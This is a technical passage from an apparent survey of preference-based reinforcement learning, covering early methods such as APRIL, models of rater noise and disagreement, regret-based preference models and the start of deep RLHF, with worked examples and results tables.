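$$F(w)=\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2+C\sum\xi_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^{\top}\mu_i-w^{\top}\mu_j\ge 1-\xi_{ij},\quad \xi_{ij}\ge 0,$$

with one constraint for each pair in which the rater preferred $i$ to $j$. The winner should score at least 1 more than the loser, and $\xi_{ij}$ is the amount by which it falls short. The constant $C$ sets the penalty for shortfalls.

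For example, suppose a robot's readings form three clusters, which correspond to facing a wall, crossing open floor and seeing a light. The proportions of time spent in each are (0.5, 0.5, 0) for run A and (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) for run B, and the rater prefers B. If $C$ is large, the fitted weights are −1.67, 0 and 1.67, so A scores −0.83 and B 0.17. A new run with proportions (0, 0.4, 0.6) would score 1.0, so the robot can identify it as promising without asking the rater.

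A cluster that no demonstration has visited gets a weight of 0, so the robot has no reason to look for it. Akrour and colleagues therefore added a diversity bonus, based on how much a new policy's behaviour differed from the most similar earlier demonstration. The bonus counted for more after a successful demonstration and less after a failure.

In a simulated maze, the robot needed 39 demonstrations on average to reach the goal when a learned estimate filtered the candidates, and 140 when the rater judged every candidate. An estimate based on the network's weights instead of its behaviour did not reduce the number of demonstrations. In a task where two robots had to explore an arena together, the learned estimate reduced the number of judgements about tenfold.

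The method saves the rater time but takes more of the robot's. In the maze, the robot made 70 trial runs between demonstrations. These runs were easy to do in a simulator, but a physical robot would have to perform them all. The rater was also simulated, and preferred whichever run came closer to the goal or reached it sooner.

### APRIL: choosing the next demonstration

The diversity bonus was a rule of thumb. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, replaced it with a rule that Viappiani and Boutilier had developed for online recommendations. The rater now compares each new demonstration only with the best one so far, $u^*$. The learner then keeps the winner, so the rule scores a candidate $u$ by the expected utility of whichever of the two is better:

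$$\mathrm{EUS}(u)=E_w\big[\max(w^{\top}u,\;w^{\top}u^*)\big].$$

The average is over all weights that agree with the answers so far, and the name stands for "expected utility of selection".

Suppose two sets of weights are equally plausible, and the best run so far has a utility of 5 under both. Candidate X has a utility of 6 under both, so it scores 6. Candidate Y has a utility of 9 under one and 1 under the other. Its average utility is only 5, but the learner can keep the earlier run if Y loses, so Y scores (9 + 5)/2 = 7 and the robot demonstrates it.

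Averaging over all the plausible weights takes too much computation when there are many clusters. APRIL instead fits the support-vector machine twice for each candidate, once as if the candidate had won and once as if it had lost. With $w^+$ and $w^-$ for the resulting weights, the approximate score is

$$\frac{w^{+\top}u}{F(w^+)}+\frac{w^{-\top}u^*}{F(w^-)}.$$

A large $F$ means the imagined answer fits poorly with the earlier ones, so the formula gives it less weight. The factors $1/F$ do not add up to 1, so the result is a rough score rather than a true average. In an artificial test, the score worked almost as well as an estimate based on 10,000 sampled sets of weights, though it became less accurate as the number of dimensions rose from 10 to 100.

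Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on the mountain car and on a 12-month version of Zhao and colleagues' cancer simulation, in which the policy could choose any dose between 0 and 1. On both problems, APRIL matched inverse reinforcement learning after about 15 rankings. Inverse reinforcement learning reached that level sooner, after two rounds on the cancer problem and about seven on the mountain car, but it started from an expert's demonstration. By contrast, preference-based policy iteration had used tens of thousands of comparisons per round on its cancer problem.

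However, a fixed rule that never made mistakes again replaced the rater. In the cancer problem, the better of two treatments was the one that ended with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity. The simulated patients could die, but the rule as described took no account of death. The experiment therefore avoided the trade-off between survival and side effects that had made the −60 reward hard to justify.

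### Learning a target policy from short clips

Watching complete runs takes time, and one run may contain both good and bad moments. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli asked for comparisons between two short segments instead. Both start from the same state and usually last 10 or 20 steps.

Their model has no utility function over features. It assumes that the rater has a target policy in mind, with unknown parameters $\theta$, and prefers the segment that is closer to what this policy would have done. The distance between a segment $\xi$ and the target policy is

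$$d(\xi,\theta)=E\left[\sum_t\big(\lVert s_t-s_t^*\rVert+\lVert a_t-a_t^*\rVert\big)\right],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the segment's states and actions, and $s_t^*$ and $a_t^*$ are those of a run of the target policy from the same starting state. The average covers the different runs the target policy might produce. The probability that the rater prefers segment $i$ is then

$$P(\xi_i\succ\xi_j\mid\theta)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d(\xi_j,\theta)-d(\xi_i,\theta)}{\sigma}\right).$$

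If segment $i$ is 1 unit from the target and segment $j$ is 2.5 units away, with $\sigma=1$, the rater prefers $i$ with probability $\Phi(1.5)=0.93$. Wilson and colleagues took this response model from Chu and Ghahramani's 2005 paper, and their citation documents that paper's influence on preference-based reinforcement learning.

The model scores a run by how closely it matches the target policy's behaviour, not by how well it does the task. A car that climbed the hill faster than the target policy would probably lose to an exact copy of the target's run. Averaging the distance can also give strange results. Suppose the target policy is equally likely to pass an obstacle one metre to the left or one metre to the right. A run that passes on the left matches the target half the time and is two metres away the other half, so its average distance is one metre. A run that drives straight into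 the obstacle is always one metre away. If only sideways position counts, the model predicts that the rater is equally likely to prefer either run.

Wilson and colleagues put a normal prior on $\theta$ and updated it with the answers. The posterior has no simple formula, so they drew samples from it with hybrid Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the posterior to move towards probable policies. The learner then used the most probable policy in the sample.

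They proposed two rules for choosing questions:

- **Query by disagreement** draws a starting state and two policies from the posterior. If the policies would behave differently enough from that state, the learner shows the rater one segment from each. Otherwise it tries another state.
- **Expected belief change** generates a set of possible questions and asks the one whose answer should change the posterior most. It measures the change by $\int|P(\theta\mid D)-P(\theta\mid D')|\,d\theta$, where $D'$ includes the new answer.

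Expected belief change serves much the same purpose as information gain. In the earlier example, two equally plausible policies give segment A a 95 per cent and a 5 per cent chance of winning. Either answer raises one policy's probability from 0.5 to 0.95 and lowers the other's to 0.05, a total change of 0.9.

The learner recovered a good policy on all four test problems, even with random questions, but on the mountain car it took more than 500 random questions to match 50 questions chosen by expected belief change. Many random policies made the car behave almost identically, so the rater saw pairs that were hard to tell apart. Careful selection also helped greatly in balancing a pole on a cart.

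It made little difference on the other two problems. Learning to control the acrobot, a two-part robot that swings itself into a handstand, took only 25 random questions. For the bicycle, Wilson and colleagues started every segment near an upright position, because from most other positions no policy could prevent a fall. This made bad policies easy to recognize, but someone had to know which starting states were useful. Expected belief change did slightly better than query by disagreement on every problem except the bicycle, but took about ten times as much computation.

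The rater in these tests was a program with a hand-designed target policy. It chose its answers at random, with probabilities given by the model's own formula, so its errors always fit the model's assumptions. The tests therefore could not show whether people judge behaviour by its similarity to a policy they have in mind.

### A model of an unreliable rater

APRIL assumed that the rater's answers contained no errors. In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag report that they could not ignore the rater's mistakes when they tried APRIL on a physical robot. A closely related paper, *Interactive Robot Education* (2013), calls the revised method interactive Bayesian policy search.

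Let $z=w^{\top}(u-u')$ be the true difference in utility between two runs. The new model assumes that the rater never errs when the difference is larger than some threshold $\delta$. Below it, the probability of preferring $u$ changes in a straight line:

$$P(u\succ u'\mid w,\delta)=\frac12+\frac{z}{2\delta}\qquad\text{for }|z|<\delta.$$

The learner does not know $\delta$. It treats the threshold as a new random value for each answer, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a limit $M$, because a rater may pay more attention to one question than to another. For positive $z$, the answer is certainly right if $\delta$ is below $z$, and follows the straight line otherwise. Averaging over the two cases gives

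$$P(u\succ u'\mid w)=\frac1M\left[\int_0^z 1\,d\delta+\int_z^M\left(\frac12+\frac{z}{2\delta}\right)d\delta\right]=\frac12+\frac{z}{2M}\left(1+\ln\frac{M}{z}\right).$$

$M$ is the difference in utility beyond which the rater cannot make a mistake, so a larger $M$ describes a less competent rater. The rater chooses the better run with probability 0.67 when the difference is a tenth of $M$, and 0.92 when it is half of $M$. The curve resembles a probit link, but $M$ is easy to interpret.

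This cutoff is also a weakness. If the rater presses the wrong button when one run is better by more than $M$, that answer has probability zero under the true utilities, so the posterior excludes them however many correct answers follow. With a probit or logit link, the same mistake would make the true utilities less probable without ruling them out.

The robot still chose its demonstrations as if the next answer would be correct. Akrour and colleagues proved that a possible mistake reduces the expected utility of the selected run by at most about $M/19.6$. Mistakes are more common when the runs are closer in quality, but each one loses less utility. The expected loss is largest when the runs' utilities differ by $0.28M$. The rater then errs 18 per cent of the time, so the average loss is $0.28M\times0.18\approx0.05M$.

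### People and robots

The first test on a physical robot used an e-puck, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which had to approach another robot with its lights on. The researchers rated each run by touching the robot's front sensors if it had done better than its previous best, or its back sensors if it had done worse. The *On-board Robot Interactive Training* version also let them touch the side sensors to mark a run as neither better nor worse, because early runs were often equally bad.

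In all five trials, the robot reached its goal after five answers. In one trial, the third answer was wrong: the rater preferred a run that had spent much less time at the goal. The robot then gave its highest weight to having nothing in sight and went the wrong way, but it recovered after the next answer. This is direct evidence that even people who design a preference-learning system make mistakes when using it, but five trials are too few to estimate how often. Recovery was also easier because the robot had only 16 possible states.

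Akrour and colleagues then studied mistakes in a simulated grid of 25 squares, where they could vary both the rater's true $M$ and the $M$ that the learner assumed. Surprisingly, when the true value was 0.25, a learner that assumed 1 received more wrong answers than one that assumed 0.25, although the rater was equally competent in both cases. The learner that assumed 1 gave each answer less weight, so it improved more slowly and kept showing poor runs that were hard to compare. The other learner soon showed runs with clearer differences, which the rater judged more accurately.

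The experiments included only learners that assumed the correct value of $M$ or a higher one, so they did not test the effect of trusting the rater too much. Because of the cutoff, a single mistake by the rater could rule out their true preferences if $M$ is too low.

Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, applied the same model to a wider range of tasks. They also pointed out that the model cannot distinguish a rater's competence from their consistency. If a rater consistently prefers the wrong behaviour, the learner cannot detect the error.

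With simulated raters, the method needed two answers on average to balance the pole, compared with about 15 for Wilson and colleagues' method. To keep the bicycle upright, it needed 15 instead of about 20. These counts are a poor measure of the rater's effort, because a successful bicycle demonstration lasted 30,000 steps, whereas Wilson and colleagues showed 300 at a time. The rater also had to compare each new run with a memory of the best earlier one. On Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall, the method learned simple movements such as raising a hand. This took 10 answers with 13 possible states and 24 answers with 20 states.

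### The early methods compared

In *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) found that the best methods typically needed 5 to 40 preferences on standard control problems. But in nearly all of these tests, a program derived the preferences from numerical returns. The small numbers also depended on describing behaviour simply, as with the nine features used for the pole. Wirth and Fürnkranz's chess work used real annotations and needed 2.12 million preferences for its best results, even with only 15 features.

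The survey also describes two robot projects that used human judgements. Jain and colleagues (2013) let people reorder a robot arm's suggested movements, or correct one directly, in tasks such as carrying a knife near a person. Kupcsik and colleagues (2015) taught a robot to hand a bottle to someone who was sitting, walking or running. They used Chu and Ghahramani's 2005 Gaussian-process model to learn the utility of different controller settings, so the full method, not just its response model, was used in robotics before neural reward models were.

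The table lists these methods alongside those from earlier sections. "Slack" means the fit allows some answers to contradict it but does not model how likely errors are.

| Method | What the rater compares | What the system learns | Noise model | Did real people answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and Ghahramani (2005) | Items | Utility of items | Probit | No |
| Brochu and colleagues (2007) | Pairs of images | Utility of image settings | Probit | Yes, five people |
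| Cheng and colleagues (2011), Fürnkranz and colleagues (2012) | Roll-outs of different actions from one state | Ranking of actions in each state | None; significance tests on repeated roll-outs | No |
| Akrour and colleagues (2011) | Whole demonstrations | Utility of behaviours | Slack | No |
| Akrour and colleagues (2012), APRIL | New demonstration and best so far | Utility of behaviours | Slack | No |
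| Wilson and colleagues (2012) | Short segments from one state | Target policy | Probit, on distance from the target | No |
| Wirth and Fürnkranz (2012, 2015), chess | Positions | Utility of positions | Slack | Yes, through existing annotations |
| Wirth and Fürnkranz (2013) | Whole trajectories | Preferences between actions | Chance of winning equals share of better actions | No |
| Akrour and colleagues (2013) | New demonstration and best so far | Utility of behaviours | Straight line with unknown threshold | Yes, the researchers |
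| Jain and colleagues (2013) | Robot-arm movements | Utility of movements | None | Yes |
| Akrour and colleagues (2014) | New demonstration and best so far | Utility of behaviours | Straight line with unknown threshold | Simulated; not specified for Nao |
| Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2014) | Trajectories from two policies | Ranking of policies | Win rates over repeated comparisons | No |
| Kupcsik and colleagues (2015) | Handovers | Utility of controller settings | Probit | Yes |

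## What the early methods assumed about the rater

Because programs answered the comparisons in most of the early experiments, the results could not show whether real people fit the methods' assumptions. As Wirth and colleagues noted in their survey, most papers did not even state what they assumed. The main assumptions were:

| Assumption | Methods that relied on it | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| One utility explains all the answers, which are therefore transitive apart from errors | Thurstone; Bradley and Terry; Chu and Ghahramani; Brochu, Akrour, Sadigh, Bıyık and their colleagues | Fürnkranz and colleagues allowed partial orders and learned preferences between actions |
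| The chance of an error depends only on the difference in utility | Thurstone's Case V; Bradley and Terry; Chu and Ghahramani; Bıyık and colleagues | Thurstone's full law lets the noise vary between options |
| Answers are independent, and the rater does not change | Every method that multiplies the probabilities of the answers together | Akrour and colleagues (2013) let the rater's attention vary from one answer to the next |
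| Raters are interchangeable | Any method that fits one utility to several people's answers, as in Bradley's taste test | Thurstone warned against pooling divided groups; Wirth and Fürnkranz compared chess positions only within a game |
| People compare segments by their total reward | Akrour and colleagues; Sadigh and colleagues | Wilson and colleagues used distance from a target policy |
| The rater sees everything that matters | All | None |
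| The behaviour on display does not influence the rater's judgement | All | None |

The row on total reward includes Akrour and colleagues because their score gives each kind of situation a fixed weight and averages the weights over the run. Until after 2017, researchers paid little attention to what raters could not see or how a learner might influence raters. Experiments and proofs have since tested the other five assumptions.

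### Cyclic preferences

A rater with a single utility can still give cyclic answers by chance. If three recipes are equally good and the rater picks at random from each pair, two of the eight possible sets of answers form a cycle, so cycles appear a quarter of the time. A single utility rules out only a lasting cycle, in which the rater, asked repeatedly, would usually choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

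A rater's preferences over trajectories form a total order only if they are transitive. Wirth and colleagues write that it is enough for the rater to strictly prefer one of every two trajectories, but a rater who consistently prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A also meets this condition.

People may give inconsistent answers for ordinary reasons. A shopper might compare two phones on price and another two on their cameras. Limited perception can also make answers inconsistent. Under Benavoli and Azzimonti's definition, a consistent person who prefers neither x to z nor z to y does not prefer x to y. Suppose someone likes warmer rooms but cannot feel a difference of less than half a degree. They do not prefer 20.8 degrees to 20.4, or 20.4 to 20, but they do prefer 20.8 to 20. Their answers break the rule even though they have a utility for temperature.

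Chau, González and Sejdinovic (2020), in *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, removed the utility function from Chu and Ghahramani's model. They placed a Gaussian process directly on $g(x,y)$, the strength of the preference for $x$ over $y$, and required only that $g(y,x)=-g(x,y)$. The kernel is

$$k_E\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=K(x,x')\,K(y,y')-K(x,y')\,K(y,x').$$

Pahikkala and colleagues had introduced this kernel in 2010, but Chau and colleagues knew of no earlier use in a Gaussian process. It has products where the 2005 model's preference kernel has sums, which changes what one answer implies about another. If recipes A, B and D are unrelated, the differences A − B and A − D have a correlation of 0.5 in the 2005 model, so a win for A over B also makes A more likely to beat D. With the new kernel, the covariance is $1\times0-0\times0=0$, so the win provides no information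 about A and D. The model can therefore represent a cycle, but it needs more comparisons to learn a simple ranking.

Chau and colleagues simulated comparisons among 30 items with five features each. The older model's accuracy fell sharply when several conflicting utility functions determined the winners, while the new model's stayed fairly stable. The older model did better when a single utility function determined all the winners and comparisons were scarce.

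They then tested the models on four real datasets, training on 70 per cent of the outcomes and predicting the rest. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Data | Gaussian process that allows cycles | Gaussian process with a utility | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fights between chameleons | 78 | 51 | 71 |
| Fights between flat lizards | 83 | 80 | 77 |
| American football, 2000 to 2018 | 59 | 51 | 65 |
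| Citations between computer-science papers | 74 | 66 | 62 |

The new model beat the older Gaussian process on every dataset, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the chameleon data. Chau and colleagues took this as support for the conjecture that real preference data are commonly inconsistent with a single ranking. But none of the data recorded a person's judgement of which option was better. A chameleon may beat one rival because of its size and lose to another because of its colour, but this has no bearing on how people compare chatbot answers.

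The logistic regression results also weaken Chau and colleagues' explanation. They trained the model on every contest twice, once in each order, which makes the best weights for the two contestants equal and opposite. It is therefore a Bradley–Terry model with a linear utility, and it cannot represent a cycle either. Yet it predicted 71 per cent of the chameleon fights correctly and did best on football. The inability to represent cycles therefore cannot be the main reason the older Gaussian process did little better than chance on those two datasets. A poor choice of kernel or length scale is a more likely cause.

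### Mistakes that do not fit the noise model

With a probit or logit link, errors become very rare as the difference in utility grows, but people also make careless mistakes, even when the right answer is obvious. Suppose a rater who otherwise never errs presses the wrong button one time in ten. The better option then wins 90 per cent of the time in every pair. A logit model fitted to any one pair still ranks the two options correctly, but it estimates a utility difference of $\ln 9\approx2.2$ whether the true difference is tiny or enormous.

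Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, measured how much such errors matter when a learned reward trains an agent. They built a benchmark with simulated raters who all had the same true reward. One rater was perfect, and each of the other five departed from perfection in a single way:

- One made errors according to the Bradley–Terry model.
- One gave the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time.
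- One declined to answer if both segments were poor.
- One reported a tie if the segments had similar total rewards.
- One was short-sighted and gave more weight to the end of each segment. In a 50-step segment, the last ten steps carried about 65 per cent of the weight.

Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms that used neural networks as reward models on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. The algorithms performed fairly well with the perfect rater and with those who skipped questions or reported ties, but often performed poorly with the raters who gave wrong answers.

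One of those two raters made errors according to the Bradley–Terry model, the noise model that both algorithms assumed. A learner with the correct noise model can allow for errors, but it cannot recover the information they destroy, and with a limited number of questions that loss can still ruin the result.

On the harder walking task, the raters who skipped questions or reported ties were more useful than the perfect rater. The perfect rater had to choose a winner even when two segments were almost equally good, and the learner could not distinguish these choices from clear preferences. Giving people a "no difference" button may therefore help more than requiring them to choose.

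Lee and colleagues also tried to correct for careless mistakes with label smoothing, which treats each answer as 95 per cent certain. It made little difference in their test. The benchmark did not cover cyclic preferences or disagreements between raters, because every answer was based on the same reward function.

### Answers that are not independent

Benavoli and Azzimonti's simulation of Alice's room temperatures showed how a learner goes wrong if it treats answers as independent when they share an error. The same problem could arise in Akrour and colleagues' experiments, where the rater compared each new run with a memory of the best one so far. If the rater misremembered that run, the error would affect every answer until a better run replaced it.

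Judgements from the same person are also correlated. Suppose ten people each judge 100 pairs of chatbot answers, and each person is equally likely to be one who picks the longer answer 90 per cent of the time or one who picks it 10 per cent of the time. If the 1,000 judgements were independent, the share favouring longer answers would have a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. The actual standard error is about 12.7 points, because the result depends mostly on which ten people took part. Collecting more judgements from the same ten people would hardly reduce this error.

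Raters may also change their answers when they believe the answers will train a system. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, cite experiments in which people did this. Some overrode their own judgement to teach the system a norm they thought it should follow. Such a person answers differently when training a system than when choosing for themselves, and a model with one fixed utility cannot fit both sets of answers.

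### Total reward or regret

Learning a reward for each step from preferences between segments requires an assumption about how people judge a whole segment. The usual assumption is that they add up the rewards in it, and that a logit link turns the difference between the two totals into the probability that a person prefers one segment to the other. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) questioned this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, using the example of two short clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding towards the wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, since nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

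Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge segments by regret, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment $\sigma$ is

$$\mathrm{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Big(\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the highest return available from state $s$.

For the cleaning robot in the earlier example, with the charger on square 3, the best undiscounted return is 8 from square 1 and 9 from square 2. One clip shows the robot moving from square 1 to square 2, and a second shows the reverse move. Each clip has a total reward of −1, so a model based on total reward predicts that 50 per cent of answers will favour each. The regret is $8-(-1+9)=0$ for the move towards the charger and $9-(-1+8)=2$ for the move away from it. With a logit link, the regret model predicts that 88 per cent of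 answers will favour the first clip.

When chance affects the results, Knox and colleagues compare the decision with the best one available and ignore how it turned out. If a lottery ticket is a bad purchase, buying it has the same regret whether or not it wins.

Whether a rater judges by total reward or by regret also affects what a learner can find out. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a gamble is equally likely to lose 10 or to win some larger prize. A rater who makes no errors and judges by total reward ranks winning first, the safe result second and losing last, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11. A rater who judges by regret would prefer the gamble when the prize is 11 and the safe action when it is 9. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited answers based on regret always identify a reward function with the right optimal policies,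 and that answers based on total reward sometimes do not.

To see which rule people follow, the researchers recruited workers online and taught them a delivery game on a 10 by 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost 1 or 2 depending on the road surface. After removing people who did poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, they had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

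Regret predicted the answers better than total reward did, with an average loss on held-out answers of 0.57 against 0.62. Guessing would give 0.69. Neither rule predicted people well, since a model could match these losses by giving every recorded choice a probability of 0.57 for regret or 0.54 for total reward. Even among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people tended to favour the segment that ended in a more promising position relative to where it began.

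With about 20 to 90 answers, reward functions learned under the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned under the total-reward model, and with about 180 or more, both always did. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the total-reward model. Without them, its reward functions led to worse driving than acting at random.

The participants had learned the rules of a small game, so they had some idea of the best route. Someone watching an unfamiliar robot may not know what the best behaviour would be, in which case they cannot accurately judge by regret. Wilson and colleagues' 2012 model has a similar weakness, since it also measures behaviour against an ideal that the rater must have in mind.

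Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later found that the rule people follow depends partly on how researchers prepare them. Displaying each segment's total reward or regret moved people's answers towards the displayed measure. Teaching people to calculate one of the measures had a similar effect, but only the training in total reward still influenced their answers in a new game, perhaps because calculating regret had tired them. Changing the wording of the question also shifted answers towards the intended measure in some settings. A preference model that fits one group of raters may therefore fit another group badly if the two groups receive different instructions.

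*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by total reward. From preferences between single moves, the learner would estimate the negative of each move's regret and treat it as a reward. For the robot, this gives 0 for moving right from square 1 and −2 for moving left from square 2. An agent that maximizes these numbers still reaches the charger. But if somebody moved the charger to square 1, the learned reward would still favour moving right, whereas the true reward would lead the robot to the charger's new position.

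The distinction matters less for most language models. Raters usually compare single responses, which training treats as one step. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the rival preference models are then largely equivalent. The distinction could matter more as developers train models on long sequences of actions.

### Pooling raters who disagree

Thurstone warned in 1927 against applying his law to a divided group. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyzed what happens when a learner does this.

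Suppose raters are comparing three options. 60 per cent of them rank the options A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. Nobody makes mistakes, and the raters compare all three pairs equally often.

| | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **B** | 0.4 | – | 1 | 0.7 |
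| **C** | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

Most raters prefer A to B, and most prefer A to C. But a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their answers gives B the highest utility, about 0.3 above A. It predicts that 58 per cent of raters would choose B over A, when only 40 per cent do.

The reason lies in how the model fits the data. At the best fit, the predicted win rates of each option add up to its actual ones:

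$$\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}}=\sum_{j\neq i}P(i\succ j).$$

An option with a higher utility has a higher total on the left, so it also has a higher total on the right. The fitted utilities therefore rank the options by average win rate. This is the ranking that the Borda count gives, a voting rule in which a candidate gets one point for every rival a voter ranks lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the result for any number of options, provided the learner has unlimited data, chooses pairs uniformly at random and can give each option any utility.

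There is a case for putting B first, because everyone ranks B first or second, while 40 per cent rank A last. But whoever designs the questionnaire can change the winner without changing anyone's preferences. A would win if option C were left out, or if the raters compared A with B more than twice as often as they compared each of them with C.

Raters can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 per cent who favour A falsely claimed to rank C above B, the average win rates would be 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B, so A would come first. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count rewards this kind of misreporting.

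The learner also cannot tell which option has the highest average utility. Suppose the larger group values A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and the smaller group values them at 0, 1 and 0.5. A has the highest average, at 6. If the larger group instead values them at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the smaller group at 0, 10 and 5, B has the highest average, at about 4.5. Both cases produce the same answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

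The same thing happens when one dataset mixes different criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public set of chatbot comparisons in which raters had judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They tested the fitted reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness comparisons preferred the harmful answer to a safe one in 4 per cent of cases, the model trained only on helpfulness comparisons in 52 per cent, and the model trained on both in 25 per cent.

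To address this, they estimated a distribution of utilities for each answer instead of a single number. In one version, each answer has a mean and a standard deviation, and the probability of a preference follows Thurstone's formula with a separate noise level for each option. The spread represents disagreement or mixed criteria, so unlike epistemic uncertainty, it does not shrink to zero with more data. Another version allows distributions of any shape. With this version, scoring each answer near the bottom of its range reduced the jailbreak figure to 13 per cent, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent.

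### When one utility is good enough

A Bradley–Terry model of 100 options has 99 free utilities, while a model with a separate probability for every pair would need 4,950 parameters. With few answers, a slightly wrong model with few parameters can predict better than a flexible one, as Chau and colleagues found in simulations with a single utility and scarce data.

The model can also rank options correctly when its noise assumption is wrong. Suppose each option's utility varies around its average for reasons the learner cannot see, such as the rater's identity or mood. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if this variation is independent and identically distributed across options, the fitted utilities rank the options by average utility. The difference between two such variations is symmetric around zero, so under a mild further condition, raters choose the option with the higher average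 utility more than half the time, even if the difference doesn't follow a normal or logistic distribution.

The guarantee fails when people disagree more about some options than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Suppose information about a grant for poor students gives 10 units of utility to the 20 per cent who qualify and annoys everyone else, lowering their utility by 1 unit. Including it raises average utility by $0.2\times10-0.8\times1=1.2$, but 80 per cent of students prefer an answer without it. A chatbot trained with a reward model fitted to their choices would learn to leave it out.

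Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only the order of the options. To weigh risks, an agent must also know how much better one option is than another.

### Modelling differences between raters

Researchers have recently begun to put the differences between raters into the model. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a common approach, which gives each rater a reliability parameter that multiplies the difference in utility. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let this parameter depend on information about the rater, such as age or education:

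$$P(i\succ j\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s(x)(u_i-u_j)}},$$

where $x$ describes the rater and $s(x)$ is the reliability. A large positive value means that the rater nearly always chooses the better answer, and zero means that they choose at random. A negative value means that they tend to choose the worse one. Setting $s(x)=1$ for everybody gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

The learner estimates the utilities and the reliabilities by improving each in turn while holding the other fixed. In simulations with 200 to 600 comparisons, the method's 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true values about 95 per cent of the time. The simulated answers were generated from the model, so this tested the calculation but not whether the model describes people accurately.

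The model allows for raters who differ in reliability but not for raters who want different things. In the example with A, B and C, changing $s(x)$ can keep the order A, B, C, reverse it or make the choices random, but it cannot produce the minority's order, B, C, A. If the learner gave a group with different values a negative reliability, it would count that group's votes for B over A as evidence that A is better.

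The answers alone don't determine which group should get the negative sign, because reversing the sign of every utility and every reliability leaves all the predictions unchanged. Liu and colleagues resolve this by fixing part of the formula for $s(x)$ in advance. This makes the calculation possible, but it also helps determine whose answers count as correct.

Other researchers fit several reward functions. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, grouped raters with similar preferences and trained a reward model for each group. They used human comparisons of Reddit post summaries and report that the separate models achieved better win rates. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether a single model can infer a new person's reward function from a few of that person's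 comparisons, without further training.

Two reward functions could represent both groups in the example with A, B and C, and a chatbot could then give each person the kind of answer they prefer. But some decisions, such as whether to refuse a dangerous request, apply to everyone. For those, the developer still has to choose a rule for combining the groups' preferences.

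## 2017: neural networks replace the Gaussian process

Most of the learners described so far needed a person to summarize behaviour in a few numbers, such as two for a mini-golf shot or four for a car. No such summary is readily available for a video game that the learner receives only as pixels. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, Christiano, Leike and colleagues used a neural network to learn the reward directly from the screen.

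### Three processes at once

An agent of this kind needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for a person to judge. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to stand in for the rater, and ran three processes side by side:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more of the reward that the model predicts.
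2. The system picks pairs of segments from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a rater as clips of one to two seconds.
3. The reward model, a neural network, keeps training on the rater's answers.

The processes run asynchronously, so the reward changes while the agent is learning from it. In the Atari games, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 answers, which gave more weight to the agent's recent behaviour.

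The rater can choose either clip, call a tie or click "can't tell". The last two options separate indifference from incomparability, as Fürnkranz and colleagues had wanted. A tie counts as half a win for each clip, but the system discards "can't tell" answers.

### Fitting a reward to clips

The model gives each step a reward $\hat r(o_t,a_t)$, where $o_t$ is what the agent observes and $a_t$ is its action. It adds up the rewards in each clip and applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the totals:

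$$\hat P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(-\left[\sum_t\hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)-\sum_t\hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)\right]\right)}.$$

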